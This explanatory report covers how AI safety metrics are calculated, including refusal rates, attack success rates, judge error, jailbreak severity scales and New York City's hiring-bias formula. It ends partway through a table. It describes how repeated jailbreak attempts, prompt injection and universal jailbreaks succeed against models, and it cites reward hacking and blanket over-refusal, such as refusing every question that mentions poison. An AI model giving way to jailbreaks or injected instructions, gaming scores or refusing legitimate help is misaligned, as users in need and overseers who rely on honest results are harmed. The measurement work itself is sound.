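# Standard definitions and formulas for AI safety metrics

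## Why the same safety result can be reported as different numbers

An AI safety metric is a number that describes how an AI system, or the company that builds it, performs with respect to a possible harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish these numbers when they release a model, usually in a report called a system card. Common metrics include the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that a model declines), the attack success rate (the share of attempts to get around its safeguards that work) and scores for dangerous skills such as hacking. No common rule exists for calculating any of them, so each company picks its own test questions, decides what counts as a failure and uses its own formula. Two companies can therefore both publish "1%" and mean quite different things.

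The terms for the parts of such a number come largely from the social sciences, where researchers have for decades measured things that can't be observed directly, such as ideology or democracy. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Microsoft Research, applies these terms to generative AI. A construct is the property someone wants to measure, such as a model's resistance to misuse. An operational definition makes the construct countable by stating what counts, on which cases, and who decides, for example "a failure is any answer that a trained reviewer judges to contain usable instructions, over these 1,000 prompts". A calculation rule is the formula, with its conventions, that turns the counts into the reported number, such as failures divided by prompts sent, with one attempt per prompt. The metric is the resulting number, such as a failure rate of 1%.

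Measuring a safety property involves a choice at every step. To measure how far a chatbot demeans social groups, Wallach and colleagues have to choose the groups, then the linguistic patterns that count as demeaning (such as equating a group with an animal or a disease), and then the people who will spot those patterns, before anyone can add up the results.

### One test, four failure rates

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 harmful prompts. The model complies fully with 10, complies partly with another 40, perhaps giving a general outline without the quantities, and refuses the remaining 950. The failure rate is 1% (10 out of 1,000) if only full compliance counts as failure, and 5% (50 out of 1,000) if partial compliance counts too.

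Now suppose that 500 of those refusals came from an input filter, a separate piece of software that screens prompts before they reach the model. An evaluator who wants to measure only the model can reasonably drop these 500 prompts, because the model never received them. The failures stay at 50, the denominator falls to 500, and the rate rises to 10%.

| What counts as a failure | All 1,000 prompts | Only the 500 that reached the model |
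|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 1% | 2% |
| Full or partial compliance | 5% | 10% |

All of these figures are correct. The 5% describes what a user of the whole product would encounter, and the 10% describes the model without the filter, which matters a lot if attackers can bypass it. But two developers selling identical systems could report 1% and 10%.

When the same safety result is reported as different numbers, the numbers lack comparability. Two developers' numbers are comparable if a difference between them reflects a difference between the systems and not between the methods. Results of 1% and 5% are comparable only if both developers treated partial answers the same way. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same system gives the same number, and validity is the degree to which a metric captures its construct. A test that returns 5.0%, 5.1% and 4.9% on three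 successive days is reliable, but it may still have poor validity if all 1,000 prompts are crude requests that no serious attacker would send. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) are mainly concerned with validity, because a confidence interval cannot make two studies comparable if they measured different things.

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), which catalogues 195 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test cases with a scoring method) from 2018 to 2026, shows that some use the same metric name for different measurements. Some refusal rates count refusals of harmful requests, so higher is better, while others count refusals of harmless requests, so lower is better, and one gives credit for abstaining under uncertainty. "Safety score" measures strict non-leakage of forbidden information in one benchmark and is a weighted measure of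 medical safety in another. Solanke did not count how often such conflicts occur across the catalogue, so their frequency is unknown, but these examples show that a shared label is not enough to make two numbers comparable.

### What a complete rule has to fix

A rule that left any of the following open would let the number move without any change in the system.

- The system tested. A model that a researcher reaches through a programming interface (an API) can behave differently from the same model inside a consumer product with web search. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) therefore recommends testing the deployed product alongside the API, and warns that draft US guidelines could miss the difference. A name like "GPT-4" is too coarse as well: the date, the settings and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) all matter.
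- The sample of cases. Of Solanke's 195 benchmarks, 165 are in English only. A model could do well on every one of those and fail in Bengali.
- The number of attempts. If a model gives way to a certain prompt 1% of the time, an attacker who tries it 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success, provided the attempts are independent.
- The judge, meaning the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Small errors do great damage when failures are rare. A judge that mistook just 2% of the 950 refusals for compliance would add 19 false failures to the 10 cases of full compliance.
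- The denominator. Someone has to say what happens to prompts that a filter blocked, to runs that crashed and to answers that the judge could not classify.
- The aggregation. If all 10 full compliances fell among 50 prompts about biological weapons, the pooled rate would be 1%, the rate for that topic 20%, and the plain average of two topics (the other with no failures) 10%. *EvalCards* (2025) describes a real case: the technical material for OLMo 2, an open language model, gave safety as a single average over six datasets, from which no reader could tell how the model did on toxicity or bias.
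- The statement of uncertainty. Ten failures in 1,000 are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A rival's 1.5% on a sample of the same size is no evidence of a worse system.

Reporting checklists already cover much of this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), for instance, includes a question for evaluators about which datasets, prompts, scoring and access conditions make a comparison fair. The answers help readers see that two numbers differ in method, but do not let them convert one number into the other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) puts public figures for ten models on a common scale across seven indicators, but it has to estimate 13 of the 70 basic entries and states that rescaling does not make the underlying tests equivalent.

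### The case for common metrics

The simplest argument concerns buyers. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that sets technical standards, illustrates it with a car dealer in *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025). A customer asks how fast a car is, how safe it is and what it costs to run, and the dealer answers that it is very fast, very safe and very cheap. People who buy AI systems often have to rely on answers this vague, which nobody would accept when buying a car.

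Regulators, the public and some of the people who build the tests have a similar interest. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), one benchmark developer said that safety benchmarks could be used to hold companies accountable independently of the companies' own development work, and to help put government regulations into practice. Other interviewees doubted that the benchmarks meant much. AI companies also call for common safety standards, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026), though much of the testing still happens inside those companies.

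Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of this idea in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML on what they call interoperability protocols. They propose that every AI system carry a "nutrition label", a file in a standard, software-readable format with comparable entries for bias, energy use and the origin of training data. Each country would keep its own legal thresholds and apply them to the same file. They expect small firms to gain most, because one label would replace separate paperwork for each jurisdiction, and they say regulators could check and compare entries automatically. They base the label on the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that an executive order and government purchasing rules made a de facto requirement in the United States.

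This is a good argument for a common format, but less clearly one for common safety metrics. Energy use has a physical unit, and the label can specify the task, hardware and measuring protocol, whereas resistance to misuse has no unit. For bias, where definitions of fairness compete, the label lets developers choose the metric as long as they explain their choice. Two developers that chose different metrics would produce files in the same format, but their numbers would not be comparable.

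Comparability does not strictly need a government, because one evaluator can run the same test on every developer's models. In August 2025 OpenAI published results from an exchange in which it and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported in December 2026 that the start-up Gray Swan had gone further, with a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. On tests of reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, rates ranged from 0.8% for one OpenAI model to 62.8% for one Google model. But an outsider cannot test a model before release without the developer's consent, or make developers use the same method for the figures they publish. An official rule could fill those gaps.

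### Two objections

One objection is that the available measures do not capture safety, so standardizing them would only make the wrong numbers easier to compare. For example, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect failure rate of 0% in the worked example. Anthropic made this point about its own field in November 2026. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's example, in which a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm can do well on a refusal test while failing to direct a person in crisis to human help.

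The refusal rate here is a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the harm that refusals prevent, which is much harder to measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to the share of cases that pass or fail, mostly without accounting for how severe a failure would be. Only 38% tie their definitions to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

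They also show how far a proxy can drift from what people care about. Their correction multiplies the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, the refusal rate was 97.8% on self-harm and 84.8% on sexual content. The failure rates, 2.2% and 15.2%, differ by a factor of seven. But self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real conversations and sexual content 5.93%, so the formula gives roughly one unrefused request in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, a factor of about 800. Yu and colleagues print 0.0012 for sexual content, but the formula gives 0.0090 from their own inputs. Readers can catch this error only because Yu and colleagues published the formula. Even the corrected number ignores severity, and one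 bad answer about self-harm may matter more than many about sexual content. Whether it does is what Wallach and colleagues would call a conceptual debate, about what to measure, rather than an operational one, about how to measure it. A government that prescribes a formula ends the operational debate but may leave the conceptual one unresolved.

The other objection is that a standard would make weak measures weaker and keep them in use. Under Goodhart's law, a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. If sales depended on the refusal rate, a developer might train its model to refuse any question containing the word "poison", including one from a parent whose child has just swallowed something. Lock-in means that a standard stays in use after better alternatives exist, because switching is difficult. If a 2023 law had required a test that asks a chatbot single questions,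 companies might still be running it today because their software and year-on-year comparisons were built around it, even after much of the risk had moved to AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

Wasi and colleagues propose three safeguards against Goodhart's law. Developers would disclose why they chose their metrics, certificates would be withdrawn when monitoring after release contradicts the certified values, and outsiders would spot-check the live system. To avoid lock-in, they propose a modular standard, with a stable core that changes every few years and extensions that change faster. The spot checks look like the strongest of these remedies, since a developer cannot easily prepare for a test it has not seen. Disclosure, however, works by letting developers choose their own scoring rules, and their numbers would be comparable only if they all used the same one.

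### What governments had prescribed by December 2026

By December 2026 no government appears to have prescribed a formula for the safety test results that frontier developers publish. China comes closest, with a standard for generative AI services that sets pass rates. The numbers that the EU and some US states set in law are for the amount of computation used to train a model, not for test results.

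On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In September, evaluators told NPR that there was no standard for what their reports include or leave out (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). Bills in Congress, including one described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would make some reviews mandatory, but they are not law. After the November elections, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any federal legislation was still unclear.

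State laws go further but don't set formulas for test results. According to Tam's *United States*, California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The British government's AI Security Institute wants to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Six governments and ten companies signed a pledge in Paris to follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, but the United States and China did not sign.

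Evidence of what happens once an official metric is in force has to come from neighbouring fields. New York City prescribes a formula for bias in hiring software that employers and auditors have had to use, although bias in hiring is not what most people mean by frontier AI safety. Self-driving cars offer a longer record. Companies that tested them on California's public roads had to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions on which the automated system stopped driving and a human took over. The state therefore fixed both the count and the denominator. Yet *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the state's own motor vehicle department did not regard the reports as comparisons between companies. Each company chose its own vehicles and routes, and the reports left out simulation and private-road testing. A company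 that tested on quiet suburban streets could report a lower disengagement rate than one that tested downtown, even if its cars were no better.

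## Attack success rates and the rating of jailbreaks

The attack success rate has the same weakness as California's disengagement rate, because whoever runs the test also chooses the conditions. The figure comes from red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find where its safeguards fail. Most published rates concern jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Testers who only want examples of bad behaviour don't need a percentage, but developers and researchers now routinely use percentages to claim that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works.

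To calculate the rate, a tester sends n harmful requests to the system, and a judge scores each response 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. With one attempt per request,

attack success rate = (sum of the judge's scores) ÷ n

The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the denominator is the number of requests, not attacks. Suppose a tester attacks each of 100 requests 50 times and counts a request as a success if any of the 50 attempts works. If exactly one attempt works for each of 30 requests and none works for the other 70, the attack success rate is 30%, although only 30 of the 5,000 attacks (0.6%) succeeded.

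### The conditions for comparing two rates

In the workshop paper *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova and colleagues (2024) advised that researchers generally should not compare attack success rates across time, settings or systems. Their longer paper, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, is more permissive and sets out when such comparisons make sense.

They treat the rate as an estimate, much as a poll of 1,000 voters is an estimate of what the whole electorate thinks. What it estimates is the attack success probability:

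α = probability that s(R, P) = 1, for requests P drawn from D under conditions C

Here R is the system's response to the request P, and s is the true criterion for success, such as an expert's ruling that the response breaks the company's policy. D is the wider population of harmful requests that the tester cares about, and C is what the attacker knows and can do. Together s, D and C make up a threat model, a term from computer security. Many studies leave the threat model vague and only name a goal like "safety" before choosing a set of prompts and reporting a percentage.

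Two attack success rates support a claim about relative safety if they have conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that lacks it because it compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. Measurement validity means that each observed rate accurately estimates its own probability, which requires prompts that really are harmful and a judge that agrees with the true criterion.

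### Repeated attempts

Comparisons of attack success rates are most obviously incoherent when the methods get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a study in which Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreaking method with an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model from Meta. The new method had a success rate of 89% and the established one 31%. But for their own method, Huang and colleagues sampled 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and gave only that one to the judge. For the established method, they sampled a single response.

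If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

For a request that works 1% of the time, this gives:

| Attempts (K) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 392 | 98% |

An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can almost always work at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap between 89% and 31% is not evidence that the new method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which gives the established method the same number of attempts. That method produces 500 candidate prompts for each request and normally uses only the last, so a tester could try 392 of them and count the request as a success if any works.

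Independence is a strong assumption, and the real chance of eventual success can be lower or higher than it implies. The chance is lower if the model always gives the same answer to a repeated prompt, or if the developer suspends accounts after several suspicious prompts. It is higher if the attacker learns from each refusal.

Applying the formula to an average is a separate mistake. Suppose a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and always refuses the other 80. The attack success rate is 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If the model instead has a 20% chance of complying with each request on every attempt, the rate is still 20% after one attempt but nearly 100% after 49. Two models with the same one-attempt rate can therefore have very different rates under repeated attempts.

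Chouldechova and colleagues took the 100 requests from the original study and sampled 49 responses to each one at each of 49 output settings, for a total of 240,100 responses from each of two sizes of Llama 2. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings made the responses more varied. More variety lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and even a small chance adds up over 49 attempts. Most of the apparent effect of certain settings came from repeated attempts.

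Chouldechova and colleagues then asked whether sophisticated jailbreaks work better than simple repetition. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues had tested 17 methods, with about 50 attempts per request, against a baseline of the same requests sent once without a jailbreak. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, the baseline success rate was 31%. The best method reached 88%, but most scored below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests 50 times each, the success rate was 83%. The 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable because the two studies used different judges, but the original comparison was clearly unfair because it allowed the baseline one attempt per request and the jailbreaks about 50.

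The 83% is also well below what the simple formula gives. If every request had a 31% chance of success on each attempt, practically 100% would succeed within 50 attempts. The 31% came from a different output setting, which may explain part of the difference, but most of it is more likely due to the model refusing some requests however often it received them.

A calculation rule could deal with much of this. It could fix the number of attempts or, better, require developers to publish the estimated success rate for each request, so that anyone could calculate the result for 10 attempts or 100. This would not cover attackers who adapt. At present, readers often can't reconstruct a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions were frequently ambiguous and that published code often left out the calculation. They had to run new experiments because the logged data from earlier ones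 was not detailed enough.

### Prompts that are not harmful and judges that are not accurate

Even when two laboratories agree on the number of attempts, their success rates can mislead if the test requests don't clearly break the policy they are meant to test. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories in the usage policies of large AI companies. Even without a jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. But some of the requests seem harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps and one about how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chu and colleagues also presented success rates above 80% for requests about political activities as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues later judged that answering only one of the ten requests in that category would clearly break OpenAI's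 policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly fine.

The judge is harder to check, because an error in judging looks exactly like a difference in safety. Let the true-positive rate (TPR) be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false-positive rate (FPR) the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, with one attempt per request,

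reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use an example in which two systems both give way to exactly half of all attacks, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The reported rates nevertheless come out at 46% and 60%. With 100 attacks on each system, the numbers behind this are:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge recognises | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
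| Harmless responses that it counts as successes | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 80% | 80% |

A buyer would conclude that System A is safer, when the only difference is in the kind of mistake the judge makes. The same judge for everyone is therefore not enough, and neither is a certificate that the judge is "80% accurate". There is a remedy if the tester knows both error rates for each system:

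true rate = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This is (46 − 16) ÷ (76 − 16), or 50%, for System A and (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), also 50%, for System B. Finding the error rates requires having experts check a sample of responses from every system, which researchers rarely do.

Unequal errors occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, as harmful, but rarely did so with other models. Other work has found that AI judges favour their own outputs. Correcting for judge errors can greatly change the rate for a safe model. For example, if the reported rate is 1.4%, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes but wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the true rate is about 0.45%.

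### Which published figures can stand side by side

Developers' own figures mostly fail these tests. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that AI companies have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with their previous one. FAR.AI publishes its own ranking, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but it is right that such a comparison can show progress without showing how the new model compares with competitors' models.

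Anthropic, for example, tested its Constitutional Classifiers, software that screens both prompts and responses, with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. It reported that the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% with the classifiers in place (Kumari, *Explained*, 2026). Those two rates are comparable if nothing else changed between the tests, but the 4.4% is not comparable with another company's rate, because that company would have used different prompts and a different judge. A developer that published only the rate without safeguards would look about twenty times worse than one that published only the rate with them.

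Outside evaluators can run the same test on models from several companies. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models on misuse for chemical weapons and reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the model. The rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates can be compared because both models faced the same attempts.

But for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page, the same start-up measures the share of cases in which an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. iAfrica reported this share as 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for an open Nvidia model. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same percentages but omits the number of attempts. Astra's 1.4% is for a single attempt and would become 19% over 15 if the attempts were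 independent, so a reader of that article could easily mistake Argon's 2.3% for the worse result. The two figures also measure different hazards, so even after adjustment they would not show which model is safer overall.

FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks, which *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

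These counts depend heavily on the choice of attacks. For Grok 4.5, the random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks (6.3% of 1,000) and the expert-guided ones 385 (77% of 500). A company that ran only random attacks could honestly report 6% for a model on which a competitor would report 77%. The threshold also matters, since an attack that worked on 70% of requests in every domain would not count. A count of zero means only that this search found no universal jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions one that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a count of zero.

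FAR.AI also gives the cost of finding a universal jailbreak: about $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 for the other two. Cost is an attractive metric because it takes the number of attempts into account and because real attackers have to spend money. However, if the cost includes what the developer charges for each prompt, a developer could look safer by raising its prices.

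| Test | Counted as a success | Attempts | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, in Kumari | A jailbreak prompt that works | 10,000 prompts in all | 86% without classifiers, 4.4% with them |
| Gray Swan, chemical misuse | A break of the safeguards | 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%, Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% |
| Gray Swan, prompt injection, in iAfrica | A compromised model | Up to 15 | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Nvidia's model 94.3% |
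| FAR.AI | An attack that works on over 75% of requests in a domain | 1,500 attacks per model | Grok 4.5 448, Gemini 3.1 Pro 249, the other two 0 |

Comparisons within a row are reasonable, subject to the judge's errors. Comparisons between rows are not.

### Rating a single jailbreak

An attack success rate counts every success equally, whether the model wrote an offensive poem or a working cyberweapon. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, proposed a scale for rating the severity of individual jailbreaks. The scale, called the Jailbreak Rating Framework, covers only cyberattacks. Version 1.0 is a draft, open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

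A rater gives the jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 on each of four components:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can use it, and it runs largely by itself |
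| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The components fall into two groups, severity (how serious the jailbreak is) and likelihood (how easily people can find and use it). The framework adds the scores for the two groups and converts the result into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a minimum and a maximum for the other components.

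Such a bound is necessary because a simple sum can rank a less dangerous jailbreak above a more dangerous one. Consider a jailbreak that anyone can find and use for many kinds of attack, but that gives an attacker only what black-market services already sell, such as flooding a website with traffic. It would score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 out of 12. Another jailbreak that unlocks the model's full abilities, but is narrow, awkward and hard to find, would score 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6. A ceiling keeps the first from getting a high rating, and a floor presumably keeps the second from getting a low one. Tom's Hardware describes the bound but not the exact cut-offs. A score of 0 means that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless.

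The proposal closely resembles one that Anthropic published in July, when it restored access to Claude Fable 5 after a suspension. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic's scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and uses much the same four measures under slightly different names. Anthropic's role in the Forum's version is unconfirmed.

A rival formula could easily rank the same jailbreaks in a different order. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a weighted sum:

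score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.30 × share of subjects it can be adapted to + 0.30 × fidelity of the output)

In 0DIN's worked example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%, which gives a score of 6.95. The formula has no term for capability gain, so a jailbreak that worked everywhere would score 10 even if it revealed only what is in any public library. A jailbreak that worked perfectly for a single purpose on a single model (one vendor of five, one model of ten and no adaptability) would score 3.65, even if that purpose was an attack on a power grid. 0DIN's formula mainly measures how widely a technique works, which may be what a team needs to decide which technique to block first, but the Forum's framework is closer to a measure of harm.

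### The precedent of software flaws

These scales are modeled on CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's draft as explicitly based on it. In version 3 of CVSS, an analyst picks a label for each property of a flaw, each label has a fixed number, and a formula combines the numbers. For example, the "attack vector" property gets 0.85 if attackers can exploit the flaw over a network and 0.2 if they need physical access.

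In 2018 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued that the CVSS formula had no formal or empirical justification. The labels have an order, but nothing establishes that the distances between them match the numbers in the formula, or that multiplying those numbers gives a meaningful quantity. The researchers also objected that many organisations treated a technical severity score as a risk score. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, dropped the old formula in version 4.0, released in 2023. It sorted the possible combinations of labels into 270 groups and based the scores on experts' comparisons between the groups.

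This criticism also applies to the Forum's draft. Because the scores are added, an extra point for ease of discovery makes up for one point less for scope, and there is no obvious reason why the two should be worth the same. The bound on capability gain reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The Forum could do what FIRST did and ask experts to rank a few hundred combinations of scores, then check whether the formula reproduces their order. That would be much less work than changing the formula after every company has built its reporting around it.

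The Forum's framework differs from CVSS in how it handles change over time. The CVSS base score describes the software flaw itself and stays the same, while CVSS accounts for changes in the threat separately. In the Forum's framework, capability gain depends on what attackers can already do elsewhere, so the baseline rises as models and tools improve. A jailbreak that scores 2 in 2026 could score 0 in 2028 if a freely available model offered the same help by then.

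A fixed baseline would soon be useless, because jailbreaks would still be rated as serious for providing abilities that everyone has. But with a moving baseline, a company's count of serious jailbreaks can fall from year to year even if its safeguards don't improve. Two ratings are also comparable only if the raters used the same baseline, so a final version would need to date every rating and list the models and tools the rater took as given. Because the baseline includes other companies' models, one developer's weak safeguards can lower the rating of a jailbreak that works on a competitor's model.

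## New York City's formula for bias in hiring software

New York City's rules prescribe a formula for measuring bias in software that employers use to screen job applicants. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021 and the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent auditor to test the software for bias every year. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require such audits of commercial systems.

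The duty falls on the employers and employment agencies that use the software, not on the vendors that build it. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers any tool whose score, ranking or recommendation is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion drawn from human judgment or other evidence. Employers must post the date of the latest audit and the source of its data on their websites. For each category of applicant, they must also post the number of people, their success rate and the impact ratio, which is the city's measure of bias. Unlike China's standard for generative AI, Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so an employer can comply by publishing even a very poor ratio.

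### The definitions

For a tool that picks which applicants go forward, or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates

selection rate = applicants in the category who go forward ÷ all applicants in the category

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates

scoring rate = applicants in the category who score above the median ÷ all applicants in the category

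In both cases,

impact ratio = rate for the category ÷ rate for the category with the highest rate

The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. In the department's example, 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) advance, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

In its first draft, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2022) used the ratio of the groups' average scores instead. That ratio depends on where the scale starts. Two groups that average 60 and 80 points have a ratio of 0.75, but adding 100 points to everyone's score would raise it to 0.89 without changing anyone's rank.

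The median solves this problem but creates another, because employers set their own cut-offs and few would fall exactly at the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in all, and many of their findings concern choices the formula leaves open.

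### Small groups, unknown applicants and test data

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the category's size and success rate. The exception makes sense because one person's result can change a small category's ratio a lot. In the department's example, 7 of 17 Native American women go forward, which gives a ratio of 0.79, and one more success would have made it 0.90.

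But a percentage cutoff doesn't measure whether a category has enough people for a reliable rate. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor may leave out a category of 1,900 people, which is plenty for a reliable rate, but in an audit of 100 applicants, the auditor has to keep a category of three. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios on the grounds that the category was too small, mostly for Indigenous groups.

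Auditors also disagreed about which categories could supply the highest rate, which is the denominator of the impact ratio. No ratio can exceed 1 if the denominator is the highest rate of all, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a ratio above 1. Suppose a very small group advances at a rate of 60%, and two large groups at 50% and 40%. The large groups' ratios are 0.83 and 0.67 if the small group's rate is the denominator, but 1.00 and 0.80 if the small group isn't eligible.

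Auditors leave applicants of unknown sex or race out of the calculation altogether and only have to report how many there were. Some applicants had unknown sex or race in 83% of the audits, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter:

lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

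The department's example has 250 unknown applicants. If all of them were Black, the impact ratio for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, instead of the reported 0.84. When Gerchick and colleagues made the same assumption for each group in the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share would be 28%.

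Audits must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's use on real applicants. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which the rules define as any data that isn't historical. The published summary must explain how the auditor obtained the test data. About 16% of audit reports relied on test data, and some auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. With enough applicants, random scores put every group's ratio close to 1 whatever the tool does, so an audit that uses them follows the formula but provides no information about the software.

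### Pooling data from several employers

Historical data can come from more than one employer. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 400 of 800 (50%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Employer 2 | 20 of 200 (10%) | 64 of 800 (8%) | 0.80 |
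| Combined | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 144 of 1,000 (14.4%) | 0.34 |

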